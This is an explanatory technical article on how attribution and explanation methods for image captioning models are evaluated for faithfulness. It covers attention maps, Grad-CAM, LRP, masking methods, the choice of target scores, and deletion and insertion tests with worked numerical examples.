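# Evaluating explanations of image captioning models, and the use of BLEU-4

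## Captioning models and the explanations made for them

An image captioning model takes an image and returns text describing it, such as "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field". Developers build these models for image search and for people with impaired sight. They usually grade the output against captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU-4, one of the oldest metrics for this, measures how often runs of one to four words in the model's caption also occur in the human ones.

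An explanation of a captioning model is meant to show what led the model to produce a caption, or one word of it. It scores each part of the picture by how much it contributed (an attribution map), and some methods also score the words already written. For "hydrant" in the caption "a red fire hydrant", the explanation might be a heatmap over the photograph and three numbers, for "a", "red" and "fire". People want explanations largely because captioning models make odd mistakes, such as naming objects that aren't in the picture, and the caption alone doesn't show why. But an explanation can also be wrong, and it is much harder to check than a caption.

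### From image to sentence

Most captioning models still have the same two parts as the model in *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014). An encoder turns the image into numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers into words. In *Show and Tell*, the encoder was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small learned filters over the image, and the decoder was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a memory that it updates with each word.

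The decoder writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the image and the prefix, meaning the tokens already written. The program picks a token, appends it to the prefix and repeats, until a special stop token ends the sentence. The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid I, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

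Here $I$ is the image and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. In the hydrant caption, the fourth factor is the probability of "hydrant" given the photograph and the words "a red fire". If every word is one token, there are twelve factors, counting the stop token, and even if each were 0.8, the caption's probability would be only about 0.07. Researchers mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not guarantee the most likely sentence, so Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial sentences after each step and extends them all by one token.

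That fourth factor depends on both the photograph and the prefix, which is a large part of why captions are difficult to explain. Training raises the probability of captions that people wrote, and in English "hydrant" often follows "fire". So the model may give "hydrant" a high probability because of the photograph, the prefix, or both. The language prior is the tendency to choose a word because it commonly follows the preceding ones, whatever the image shows. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) ask whether a model captioning a video wrote "woman" because it recognised one or because "A woman" is a likely way to start a sentence.

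In *Show and Tell* the image entered the LSTM once, before the first word. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, gave the decoder access to separate image locations at every step. Their encoder produces a vector $a_i$ for each location $i$. At step $t$ a small network scores every location, using $a_i$ and the decoder's memory, and the scores are then normalized into positive attention weights $\alpha_{ti}$ that sum to one. In the simpler of their two versions, the decoder uses the weighted sum $\hat{z}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$ to predict the next word. Because the decoder's memory depends on the prefix, the weights do too, so changing the earlier words may change the attention map for "hydrant" on the same photograph.

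Later captioners replaced the LSTM with the Transformer, which stacks many layers of attention, each with several parallel "heads". This made them more accurate but harder to interpret. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* notes that the early models had a single layer of attention weights that anyone could overlay on the image, whereas a Transformer has a separate attention distribution in each head of each layer.

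Today the captioner is often a multimodal language model, a general text generator that also accepts images. Anyone can download the weights of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The model receives the image as a sequence of visual tokens alongside a written prompt ("Describe this image"), so every factor of the product is conditioned on the prompt as well as the image and the prefix. Explaining a caption also takes more computation. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a single trial with part of the picture hidden may involve running the visual encoder, fusing image and text, and generating the language again.

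### What the datasets supply

The standard collection is MS COCO, and *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes its captions. It has five reference captions (captions written by people, used to score a model's caption) for each of roughly 164,000 images, and 40 for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images. The caption writers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out unimportant details and proper names. An object may therefore be in plain view but missing from all five captions.

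COCO also has boxes around objects in 80 categories, including fire hydrants. Flickr30k, the other common collection, likewise has five captions per image. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) links phrases in the collection's 158,000 captions to 276,000 hand-drawn boxes. Researchers can use such boxes to find the hydrant in an image, but no dataset can show which pixels a given model used to write "hydrant".

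### Families of explanation

The hydrant caption comes from *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), which compared several kinds of explanation on models trained with COCO and Flickr30k. The table shows what each family of explanations needs and what it returns when the target, the output to be explained, is the word "hydrant".

| Family | What it needs | What it returns for "hydrant" |
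|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The weights that the model computes anyway | One positive weight per image location, summing to one, for each head |
| Gradient methods, such as Grad-CAM | The model's internal features and gradients | A coarse map of supporting regions; a gradient score for each of "a", "red", "fire" |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All weights and activations | A positive or negative score for every pixel and every preceding word |
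| Masking methods, such as RISE and SHAP | Output probabilities on many altered images | A score per pixel or region |
| Search over regions | Output probabilities on many altered images | A ranking of regions, most important first |

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some internal quantity rose slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the score $y$ of the target and compute its gradient with respect to the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one learned feature occurs at each location. They average each map's gradient over all $Z$ locations to get a weight $c_k$, add up the maps with those weights, and set negative totals to zero:

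$$c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k c_k A^k\Big)$$

The map $L$ has the resolution of the feature maps, 14 by 14 in their networks, so it can locate a hydrant but not its bolts. The score $y$ can be for a class, a word or a caption. In a second paper on the method, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), $y$ was the log probability of a whole caption. For one photograph, the map covered the pizza and the man named in the caption but not the woman beside them, whom the caption did not mention. To score the preceding words, Sun and colleagues add up the gradients at the vectors that represent those words.

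Token Activation Maps, a recent method for multimodal language models, do not use gradients. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes the method as comparing the model's last-layer state at each image position with the output vector for a given word. A position scores highly for "hydrant" if its state points towards that word's output vector.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the raw score of the target word and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the unit's total. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs added 3 and −1, for a total of 2, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. The actual rule includes a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Each pixel and each preceding word ends up with a share of the relevance, which is positive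 if it supported "hydrant" and negative if it counted against it. For the last word of the caption, "field", Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may draw on "sitting", "in" and "a".

Their version of LRP makes a simplification that affects the scores for words: it treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends no relevance back through the calculation that produced them. If "fire" helped the model predict "hydrant" by steering attention to the right spot, the score for "fire" does not include that help.

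Masking methods don't need access to the model's internals. *RISE* (2018) repeatedly hides random parts of the image, keeps the prefix fixed, and records the probability of the next word each time. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score as the model's average prediction over the masks that leave that pixel visible. An irrelevant pixel does not score zero, so the scores have to be compared with each other. If the probability of "hydrant" averages 0.7 when a pixel on the hydrant is visible and 0.5 when a pixel of sky is visible, the informative quantity is the difference of 0.2. If "a red fire" were enough to produce "hydrant" without the image, every pixel would score about the same, but a plotting program that stretches the colours to fill the scale could still make the noise look like a pattern.

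SHAP divides the difference between the prediction on the full input and the prediction on an empty one among the regions. Each region gets its average effect over all the orders in which the regions could be added back. With more than a handful of regions, there are too many orders to try, so practical versions estimate the average. RISE uses random masks, whereas Ramanishka and colleagues keep one region's features, discard all the others, and measure how probable the word remains.

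Methods in the last family search for the regions directly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, cut the image into irregular patches and rank them with a method named EAGLE. It gives a set of patches a high value if the patches alone make the target tokens probable and the image without them makes the tokens improbable. The method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the patch that raises this value most, until all the patches are ranked. The number of model runs is about half the square of the number of patches, so 64 patches require 2,080 runs. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, Chen and colleagues report that their search took 258 seconds and a gradient-based method took 15, although the search used less than half the memory.

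### Caption quality, plausibility and faithfulness

Each of these methods will produce a map for "hydrant", and the maps will often differ. Before testing them, it helps to define what makes one map better than another. Caption quality is how well the caption describes the picture, which BLEU-4 estimates by comparing the caption with reference captions. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output. People can't judge faithfulness well by eye because they see the picture and the map but not the model's computation.

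A caption can be good even when its explanation is neither convincing nor true to how the model produced it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that hydrants nearly always stood on mown grass in a captioner's training photographs, and that the model now writes "a red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field" whenever it detects such grass, whatever is standing there. Given a photograph of a real red hydrant on a lawn, it writes the right caption. An explanation method then marks a patch of sky for the word "hydrant". This explanation would convince nobody, and it is also false, because the model used the grass.

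With a red postbox on the same lawn, the model writes the same caption, which is now wrong. The postbox did not influence the caption, but one method returns a map that neatly covers it. Most viewers would accept this map because they would assume the model mistook one red object for another, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. A different method marks the grass. This is the only one of the three maps that shows what the model used, though most viewers would take it for a fault in the method. It is a faithful but implausible explanation of a wrong caption.

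### Attention as explanation

Attention maps are a natural place to look for this kind of problem, because the model already produces them and they look persuasive. Xu and colleagues presented theirs as a way to visualise what the model "sees", and used them to make sense of wrong captions, such as one about a woman holding a clock. The practice spread, and in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of research from 2020 to early 2024, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found that attention was the most common basis for explaining models that combine several kinds of input.

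The standard objection is that an attention weight shows where information flowed but not whether it affected the prediction. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that masking an image region with high attention may leave the prediction unchanged. He also cites work on language models, by Jain and Wallace among others, in which researchers altered the attention weights without changing the predictions. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that attention in vision-language models may yield plausible explanations that are only weakly faithful. Direct evidence comes from *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which plots each head's image attention against a separate measure of how much that head mattered and finds no significant correlation in any of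 the models.

There is also evidence in favour of using attention as an explanation. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a test on a visual question benchmark in which hiding the regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. The gap is large, but the attention came from a component whose job is to locate evidence, and the outputs were answers to questions rather than captions. This result is also compatible with the earlier one about heads, because attention could be a good guide to which regions matter and a bad guide to which heads matter. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) treats the debate as open and favours building attention weights into established explanation methods, for instance by multiplying them by gradients.

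A third group of findings shows that a well-placed attention map does not guarantee a correct output. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly, and *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites similar results. These errors do not make the attention map unfaithful, since the model may well have used the region but used it badly.

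Captioning adds a difficulty of its own, and it is visible in the formula by which Xu and colleagues predict the next word:

$$p(w_t \mid I, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) \propto \exp\big(L_o(E\,w_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z \hat{z}_t)\big)$$

$L$ and $E$ are learned matrices. The bracket contains three terms: the previous word, the decoder's memory $h_t$, and the attended image $\hat{z}_t$. The attention weights divide up only the third term, and they sum to one however much that term affects the choice of word. After "a red fire", the first two terms might be enough to produce "hydrant" even on a blank image, yet the attention map for the real image would still highlight the hydrant, as though the word depended on the image. Sun and colleagues' main criticism of attention in captioning is that it can show where objects are but cannot separate the contribution of the image from that of the text.

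Adaptive attention, one of the two designs they tested, gives a weight $\beta_t$ to a vector that represents the text and leaves $1-\beta_t$ for the image. But $\beta_t$ does not exactly measure the text's share, because image and text information are already mixed when it is applied. The text vector comes from a memory that also receives an average of the whole image's features at every step, and the weights over the image depend on a memory that contains the earlier words.

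Some newer methods for multimodal language models rank image and text tokens together in one list. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that this joint attribution can under-represent the visual evidence relative to the text, which pushes the image regions that support the response down the ranking. It corrects for this by rescaling the two sets of scores according to how much the probability of the response changes with each kind of input.

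## Choosing what to explain: how a caption differs from a class label

Researchers built most explanation methods, and most tests of faithfulness, for image classifiers. A classifier takes one image and returns one score for each entry in a fixed list of classes, perhaps 0.7 for "sheep" and 0.2 for "cow", so explaining "cow" means explaining a single score. A faithful map marks the pixels that affect this score, which should fall when those pixels are hidden and stay high when only they are shown. *RISE* describes a classifier that detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep, and a tester can check the map by covering that sheep and measuring the "cow" score again.

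A captioning model returns a sentence, which has no single score to explain, so testers must choose one. Two testers who choose different scores can reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation map.

### What changes when the output is a sentence

The most obvious difference is that a caption has more outputs. The hydrant caption amounts to a dozen classifications in a row, each with its own evidence, so a map that is faithful for "hydrant" may be useless for "field". *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a method that merges the maps for individual tokens into one map for a whole response. In one of the paper's examples, however, a model describing dishes of food mentioned noodles, and the map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing noodle-like in it. In a merged map, a reader could easily mistake that area for evidence about the rice.

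Each word the model chooses also depends on the words before it. When those words alone make "hydrant" likely, masking image regions won't lower its score, whatever the order, so a masking test can't distinguish between explanation maps.

The image can also affect a word indirectly, through the words generated before it. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, an officer's cap supported an answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when counting only direct contributions, but second when counting every path through the generated words. Both rankings may be correct, because direct influence and total influence are different quantities, and a test has to choose one.

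Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* that the map for one token can also share patterns with the maps for earlier tokens, even punctuation. Their method computes a map for each preceding token, combines these maps, fits the combination to the target token's map, and subtracts the fitted part. This makes the map cleaner, but when "fire" and "hydrant" really depend on the same pixels, the subtraction could remove true evidence. To limit this loss, the method gives less weight to an earlier position if the model's most likely words there resemble its most likely words at the target position.

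Many tokens can be predicted without image evidence. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it answered Leonardo da Vinci. They then blurred the picture completely and measured the probability of each token of that answer again. Words such as "was" and "by" kept nearly the same probability because they are predictable from the grammar. So did "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", because they are predictable from the start of the name. If a model's vocabulary splits "hydrant" into pieces, the later pieces will be just as insensitive to the picture, and a test that counts every token equally will give them as much weight as the first.

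Several captions can be equally correct for one image. "A fire hydrant on a lawn" would describe the hydrant photograph as well as the caption the model generated. The model divides probability between the two, and masking a patch of sky might shift some of it from the generated caption to the alternative. The generated caption's score would then fall, and the test would count the sky as evidence for that caption, even though the model's interpretation of the scene had not changed.

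Changing one word can also change every later word, because it becomes part of their prefix. Xing and colleagues note that the first token often determines the structure of the whole sentence. If a mask changes the first word from "a" to "there", few words in the caption may keep their original positions, even if the mask hid nothing important. The amount of text that changes is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the mask removed.

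### Scoring the words of the original caption

Let $p_t(I)$ be the probability of the caption's token $w_t$, given the image $I$ and the original tokens before it. The narrowest target is this probability or its logarithm. It is the closest equivalent in captioning to a class score, and explaining it shows why the model wrote this word at this point. The target can also be the probability of a word the model did not write. For a photograph whose generated caption mentioned a horse and carriage, *RISE* also maps the evidence for beginning the sentence with "White".

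A contrast between two candidate words, $a$ and $b$, shows why the model preferred one to the other at position $t$:

$$d_t(I) = \log p(a \mid I, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}) - \log p(b \mid I, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. That total cancels in the subtraction, so $d_t$ is the difference between the two words' raw scores, and no other word affects it. Any support the prefix gives to both words cancels too. After "a man riding a", "horse" and "motorcycle" are about equally likely given the text alone, so most of the difference between their scores should come from the picture. The map still depends on which word is used for comparison. Comparing "horse" with "motorcycle" might highlight the whole animal, while comparing it with "donkey" might highlight only the ears.

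Chen and colleagues use a related target to explain wrong answers about whether an object is in a picture. When the model outputs "Yes" and the correct answer is "No", they compute the map for "No", which shows what in the image would have supported the correct answer.

For a phrase or a whole caption, the simplest target is the sum or the mean of the probabilities at a chosen set of positions $T$:

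$$\bar p_T(I) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_t(I)$$

Chen and colleagues use the sum, which ranks masks in the same order as the mean because the number of tokens stays the same. The log-likelihood adds up logarithms instead:

$$\ell_T(I) = \sum_{t \in T} \log p_t(I)$$

If $T$ covers the whole caption, this is the logarithm of the caption's probability. *Tracing the Evidence* divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens and exponentiates the result. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities and puts long and short responses on one scale.

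The mean and the log-likelihood can behave very differently. Suppose a caption has ten tokens, two of which name objects. On the full image, the object tokens have a probability of 0.9 each and the other eight have 0.95 each. Mask A hides the objects, so the probability of each object token falls to 0.1 and the others stay the same. Mask B leaves the objects visible but disturbs the rest of the picture, so the probability of each of the other eight tokens falls to 0.75.

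| | Full image | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two object tokens | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Each of the eight other tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Mean probability | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Probability of the whole caption | 0.54 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.62 | −5.02 | −2.51 |

Under mask A, the probability of each object token falls by 0.8, but the mean falls by only 0.16. The mean can't fall much further, because the other eight tokens stay at 0.95 and would keep it at 0.76 even if both object tokens dropped to zero. Mask B also lowers the mean to 0.78, so a tester who looked only at the mean would judge the two masks equally damaging. But the probability of the whole caption falls by a factor of 81 under mask A and only about 7 under mask B.

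With log-likelihoods, one unusual word can dominate the result for a caption, even though the model was unlikely to write that word with or without the mask. This is because a drop in a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the log-likelihood as much as a drop from 1 to 0.01.

### Keeping only the image-sensitive tokens

One remedy is to leave out the eight tokens that don't need the picture. Xing and colleagues compute a log ratio for each token,

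$$r_t = \log p_t(I) - \log p_t(\tilde I)$$

where $\tilde I$ is the fully blurred image. They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, and use the log-likelihood of those tokens as the target. They always exclude the first token, which often reacts strongly to the blur because it decides how the sentence will run. In the ten-token caption, suppose that blurring the whole picture has the same effect as mask A. The two object tokens then have a ratio of about 2.2 and the others have a ratio of 0, so the rule keeps only the object tokens. Their mean falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the dilution is gone.

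Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule in their evaluation, calling a token sensitive if its score changes by more than 0.2 when they mask the entire image. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, in a test that restores image regions one after another, their method beat the better of two other methods by 12.7% when they evaluated all tokens and by 29.6% when they evaluated only the sensitive ones.

A jump of that size supports the main objection to selection, which is that the rule shapes the result. The rule keeps certain tokens because masking the image lowers their probability, so finding the same drop in the test is not evidence about the map, although the speed of the drop as the best-ranked regions are removed still is. Selection also discards the tokens that would expose a language prior. If the model wrote "hydrant" because of "fire", blurring the image does not change the probability of "hydrant",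 and the rule drops it. The explanation then covers only the remaining tokens, perhaps "red" and "grass", without indicating that the caption's main object is missing.

Chen and colleagues also object that a token's probability may rise and then fall as regions return to a blank image. A token could have a probability of 0.6 with both the full image and the blank one, yet reach 0.9 in between. Comparing only the two endpoints would class it as insensitive to the image, although the image affects it. They present their own search as having the advantage of not needing to select tokens first. But the definition of sensitive tokens they use for scoring relies on the same two endpoints.

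A rule that doesn't use the masked image avoids the circularity. It could select words from a list of COCO's object categories, or a program could pick out keywords. Xing and colleagues tried keywords, which did almost exactly as well as their own rule on one of three datasets. But this method selects whole words, so it also keeps the predictable later tokens of a word. Testers can limit the bias from any rule by choosing the rule before they see the maps and by reporting the score for all tokens beside the score for the selected ones.

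The choice of images needs the same care. Before comparing explanation methods, Xing and colleagues discarded questions that any of the models could answer about as confidently with the picture blurred. This left between 34% and 47% of the questions in three benchmarks. The step is sensible because there is nothing to locate when a model does not use the picture, but it limits the results to the minority of questions where the picture clearly affected every model's confidence.

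### Comparing captions by meaning

All of these targets depend on the exact wording of the original caption. A target based on meaning does not. The model writes a new caption $c'$ for the masked image, and a sentence encoder $E$, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, processes both the new caption and the original $c$. The target is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s = \cos\big(E(c), E(c')\big)$$

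If the two captions mean nearly the same thing, $s$ should be close to 1 even when they share few words.

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so sometimes the only option is to compare texts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the average log probability of the original output where that is available. Otherwise it compares the new text with the original, using either cosine similarity or a second model that estimates whether the original implies the new text. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) also generates a new output for every altered prompt and measures how much it differs from the original.

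*Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete explanation method for captioning built on this target. Cafagna and colleagues reject token-by-token maps for two reasons. First, the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, so in their view an explanation has to cover the whole caption at once. Second, token maps are slow to compute because each token needs its own SHAP calculation. To save time, people use fewer masks or coarser regions, which can make the maps misleading. They do accept that token maps are useful for checking whether the image supports a particular noun or verb.

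Their method first divides the image into about ten regions using the captioning model's image encoder. It factors the activations of the encoder's last layer into a few recurring patterns, turns each pattern into a mask, and adds one more mask for the rest of the image. In one photograph, three of the regions roughly matched a face, a glass and a shirt, while others followed the edges and corners of the frame. The program then runs the model on different combinations of regions, with everything else hidden. For each combination, the model generates a caption and the program computes $s$. $M$ regions give $2^M$ combinations, or 2,048 for 11 regions.

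The last step fits a linear formula to these results:

$$s \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $\phi_i$ is the region's score. A positive score means that showing the region tends to bring the caption closer to the original. The combinations do not count equally in the fit. One with $k$ visible regions has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

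which is largest when nearly all or nearly none of the regions are visible. These weights are what make the fitted scores equal to SHAP's averages over all the orders in which the regions could return. When there are too many combinations to try, the program starts with those that have the largest weights. In one example, the model was asked what a person was doing and answered "drinking", and the region containing the glass received a positive score. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) follows a similar plan, with whole objects from a segmentation program as the regions.

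The argument from computing time is weaker than it looks. As Xing and colleagues note, a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in an existing caption. The same 2,048 masked images could therefore serve all the tokens at once. Writing 2,048 new captions takes longer because the model must produce each one token by token.

The argument from meaning is better, though the log-likelihood also covers the whole caption. Similarity adds tolerance of rewording: if hiding some sky turns "sitting in the grass" into "on a lawn", $s$ should barely change. But the explanation now depends on a second network, the sentence encoder $E$. If hiding the hydrant turns "a red fire hydrant" into "a red postbox", and $E$ places the two close together, $s$ hardly changes and the region gets a score near zero. A reader would then mistake a weakness of the encoder for a fact about the captioning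 model. A single number also can't show what changed, since a caption that lost the hydrant and one that lost the field might have the same $s$.

### Fixed-prefix scoring and regeneration

Measuring similarity in meaning requires regeneration, in which the model writes a new caption for the masked image. The other targets use fixed-prefix scoring, which computes the probability of each original word given the masked image and the original words before it. Only the image changes, so fixed-prefix scoring measures how strongly the image supports those particular words. Regeneration keeps only the model, its prompt and the rule for picking tokens constant, and shows what the model would have written without the hidden region.

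In the painting example, scoring the original answer and generating a new one give different results. When the original answer was kept fixed, blurring the picture hardly changed the probabilities of "da", "V" and "inci". But when LLaVA-1.5 wrote a new answer for the blurred picture, it named Vincent van Gogh. Both results are correct. The model doesn't begin Leonardo's name without the painting, but once the name has begun, the rest is nearly certain either way.

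The hydrant could produce the same conflict. If a mask covers it, the word "hydrant" might still have a probability of 0.9 after "a red fire", so a map for that token would assign the region almost no importance. But the regenerated caption might be "a field with trees in the background", which would make the region look decisive. Fixed-prefix scoring does detect the loss, but in the lower probabilities of "red" and "fire". A tester who scores only the token "hydrant" would miss this drop, which the log-likelihood of the whole caption includes.

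Regenerating the caption can also fail to show the effect of a region that matters. If a mask lowers the probability of "hydrant" from 0.9 to 0.5 and the next most likely word has only 0.2, a model that always picks the most likely token produces the same caption as before. When two words are nearly tied, a trivial mask can change which one the model picks and alter the rest of the sentence. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the caption may change even without a mask, so testers first need to measure how much the captions vary on the full image.

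*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), a study of methods for correcting single facts in a trained language model, concludes that tests should not hold the text fixed. Tests of these methods often do so through teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding words at every step and so stops one error from leading to the next. When the models wrote freely, every method scored lower, and the weakest methods lost the most.

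That conclusion is right when the question is whether a model can produce the correct answer unaided, but it doesn't fully transfer to explanation. In a captioning test, the model wrote the prefix, so holding it fixed gives the model no outside help and keeps the test on the caption that needs explaining. However, fixed-prefix results are weak evidence about what the model would have written instead.

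Chen and colleagues use both procedures in turn. To explain a false "Yes" or "No", they first use the probability of the correct word to find the regions responsible for the error. They then remove those regions step by step, letting the model answer again, and measure how much of the image they must remove before the answer is correct. Studies that apply BLEU-4 to masked images have to generate a new caption, because BLEU-4 compares sentences and keeping the original caption would leave no new sentence to compare.

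| Target | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Why this word, after these words? | The prefix alone may keep the probability high |
| Contrast between two words | Why this word rather than that one? | The map depends on the rival word |
| Sum or mean of token probabilities | How well does the image support the words on average? | Tokens that need no image hide large losses at object words |
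| Log-likelihood | How likely is the model to write exactly this caption? | One improbable token can dominate, and rewording counts as a loss |
| Image-sensitive tokens only | What supports the words that react to the image? | The selection rule shapes the result and can hide a language prior |
| Similarity in meaning after regeneration | Which regions keep the caption's meaning the same? | The sentence encoder decides which changes count |

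## Masking and restoring image regions

Once a tester has chosen a target, the natural way to check an attribution map is to hide the regions with the highest scores and see whether the target falls. *RISE* turned this idea into two tests. In the deletion test, the tester hides regions one at a time, starting with the highest score. In the insertion test, the tester starts with the whole picture hidden and restores the regions in the same order. If the map is faithful, the target should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

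Researchers who claim that one explanation method for captions is more faithful than another mostly rely on two tests, masking image regions and restoring them. Both are easy to run, but the scores depend on choices that papers don't always state, and a method can score well for reasons that have little to do with which parts of the image the captioning model used.

### From caption to curve

The model first captions the original image, always picking the most likely token so that the result is repeatable. The tester stores both the caption's text and its tokens, because splitting the text again might produce different tokens. The tester then chooses a target, such as the probability of "hydrant" after "a red fire", and computes a map for that target.

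The tester next divides the image into regions and ranks them by their scores in the map. The regions may be single pixels, squares, or superpixels (irregular patches that follow the edges in a picture). If the regions are equal in size, the tester can sum the scores inside each one. Superpixels vary in size, and a sum would favour the large ones, so an average is safer. Negative scores keep their sign, so regions that counted against "hydrant" rank at the bottom, and hiding them should make the word more probable.

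A model needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means painting something over it. The usual fills are the average colour of the training images, a heavily blurred copy of the same picture, and black. The average colour leaves a flat patch with sharp edges. Blur avoids the edges but keeps the rough colours, so the hydrant becomes a red smudge on green that a model may still recognise. Black removes the colours, but a model can mistake it for a dark object. With a multimodal language model, a tester can also replace the visual tokens instead of the pixels. *Tracing the Evidence* does this in one step of its method, using the vector that the model reserves for padding.

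The tester covers the regions in steps and scores the target after each one. Fixed-prefix scoring takes one pass through the model per step. With regeneration, the tester compares captions, using a measure such as similarity in meaning or BLEU-4. The insertion test starts from a fully covered image and uncovers the regions in steps, with the same scoring.

The area under the curve turns the scores into one number. For $K$ equal steps with scores $s_0,\dots,s_K$, it is

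$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A better map gives a smaller area under the curve in the deletion test and a larger one in the insertion test. Suppose two methods each produce a map for "hydrant", and the tester hides a quarter of the image at a time. The last row of the table shows the average of the curves from many random orders.

| Share of image hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
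|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Random orders | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

For map A, the four averages are 0.60, 0.225, 0.125 and 0.10, and a quarter of their total is 0.26. Every order begins with the full picture and ends with the same blank one, so all the curves start and end at the same values, and only the middle of the curve can distinguish one map from another. If the first quarter alone had brought the probability down to 0.10 and it had stayed there, the area would have been 0.20, so map A's score is close to the best that such coarse steps allow.

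Map B is no better than chance by this measure, because its curve has the same area as the random orders. On its own, map B might look reasonable, since its curve also falls from 0.90 to 0.10. A deletion score therefore means little without a random ranking to compare it with. The two curves differ in shape. Map B does slightly worse than chance over the first half of the image, then its curve drops sharply when the third quarter disappears, so much of the evidence is probably in regions that map B ranked just below the middle. The area alone doesn't show this, which is a good reason to publish the curve as well.

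### An early test with a single step

In 2020, Sun and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test on captions, with a single deletion step instead of a curve. They had trained two captioning models, Ada-LSTM and MH-FC. Ada-LSTM combines the adaptive attention described earlier with two LSTMs, one that tracks the sentence and one that helps predict the word. MH-FC has eight attention heads, a gate that limits how much image information gets through, and a single layer that predicts the word. Sun and colleagues used only Ada-LSTM for the image test because handling MH-FC's eight sets of attention weights would have taken too much computation.

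The test covered 9,645 object words that the model wrote for COCO test images. For each word, Sun and colleagues added up the map's scores within 8-by-8 patches, filled the 20 highest-scoring patches with the average of the training data, and had the model write a new caption. They counted how often the word was missing from the new caption. They used random patches as a baseline.

Object words disappeared more often when the patches were chosen with LRP, Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM than with the coarser maps. Guided Backpropagation passes the gradient back to individual pixels while discarding negative parts, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. Sun and colleagues took this difference as evidence that explanation methods reveal information that attention heatmaps miss. Their text gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

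The size of the patches may have helped the winners. If each patch measures 8 by 8 pixels, 20 of them cover less than 3% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for the encoder. A coarse map would tend to put all 20 in one clump. A fine-grained map can scatter them along the outline of an object, and breaking up an outline may do more damage than covering one spot. (If "8 by 8" means a grid of 64 patches instead, the mask covers almost a third of the image, and this explanation loses most of its force.)

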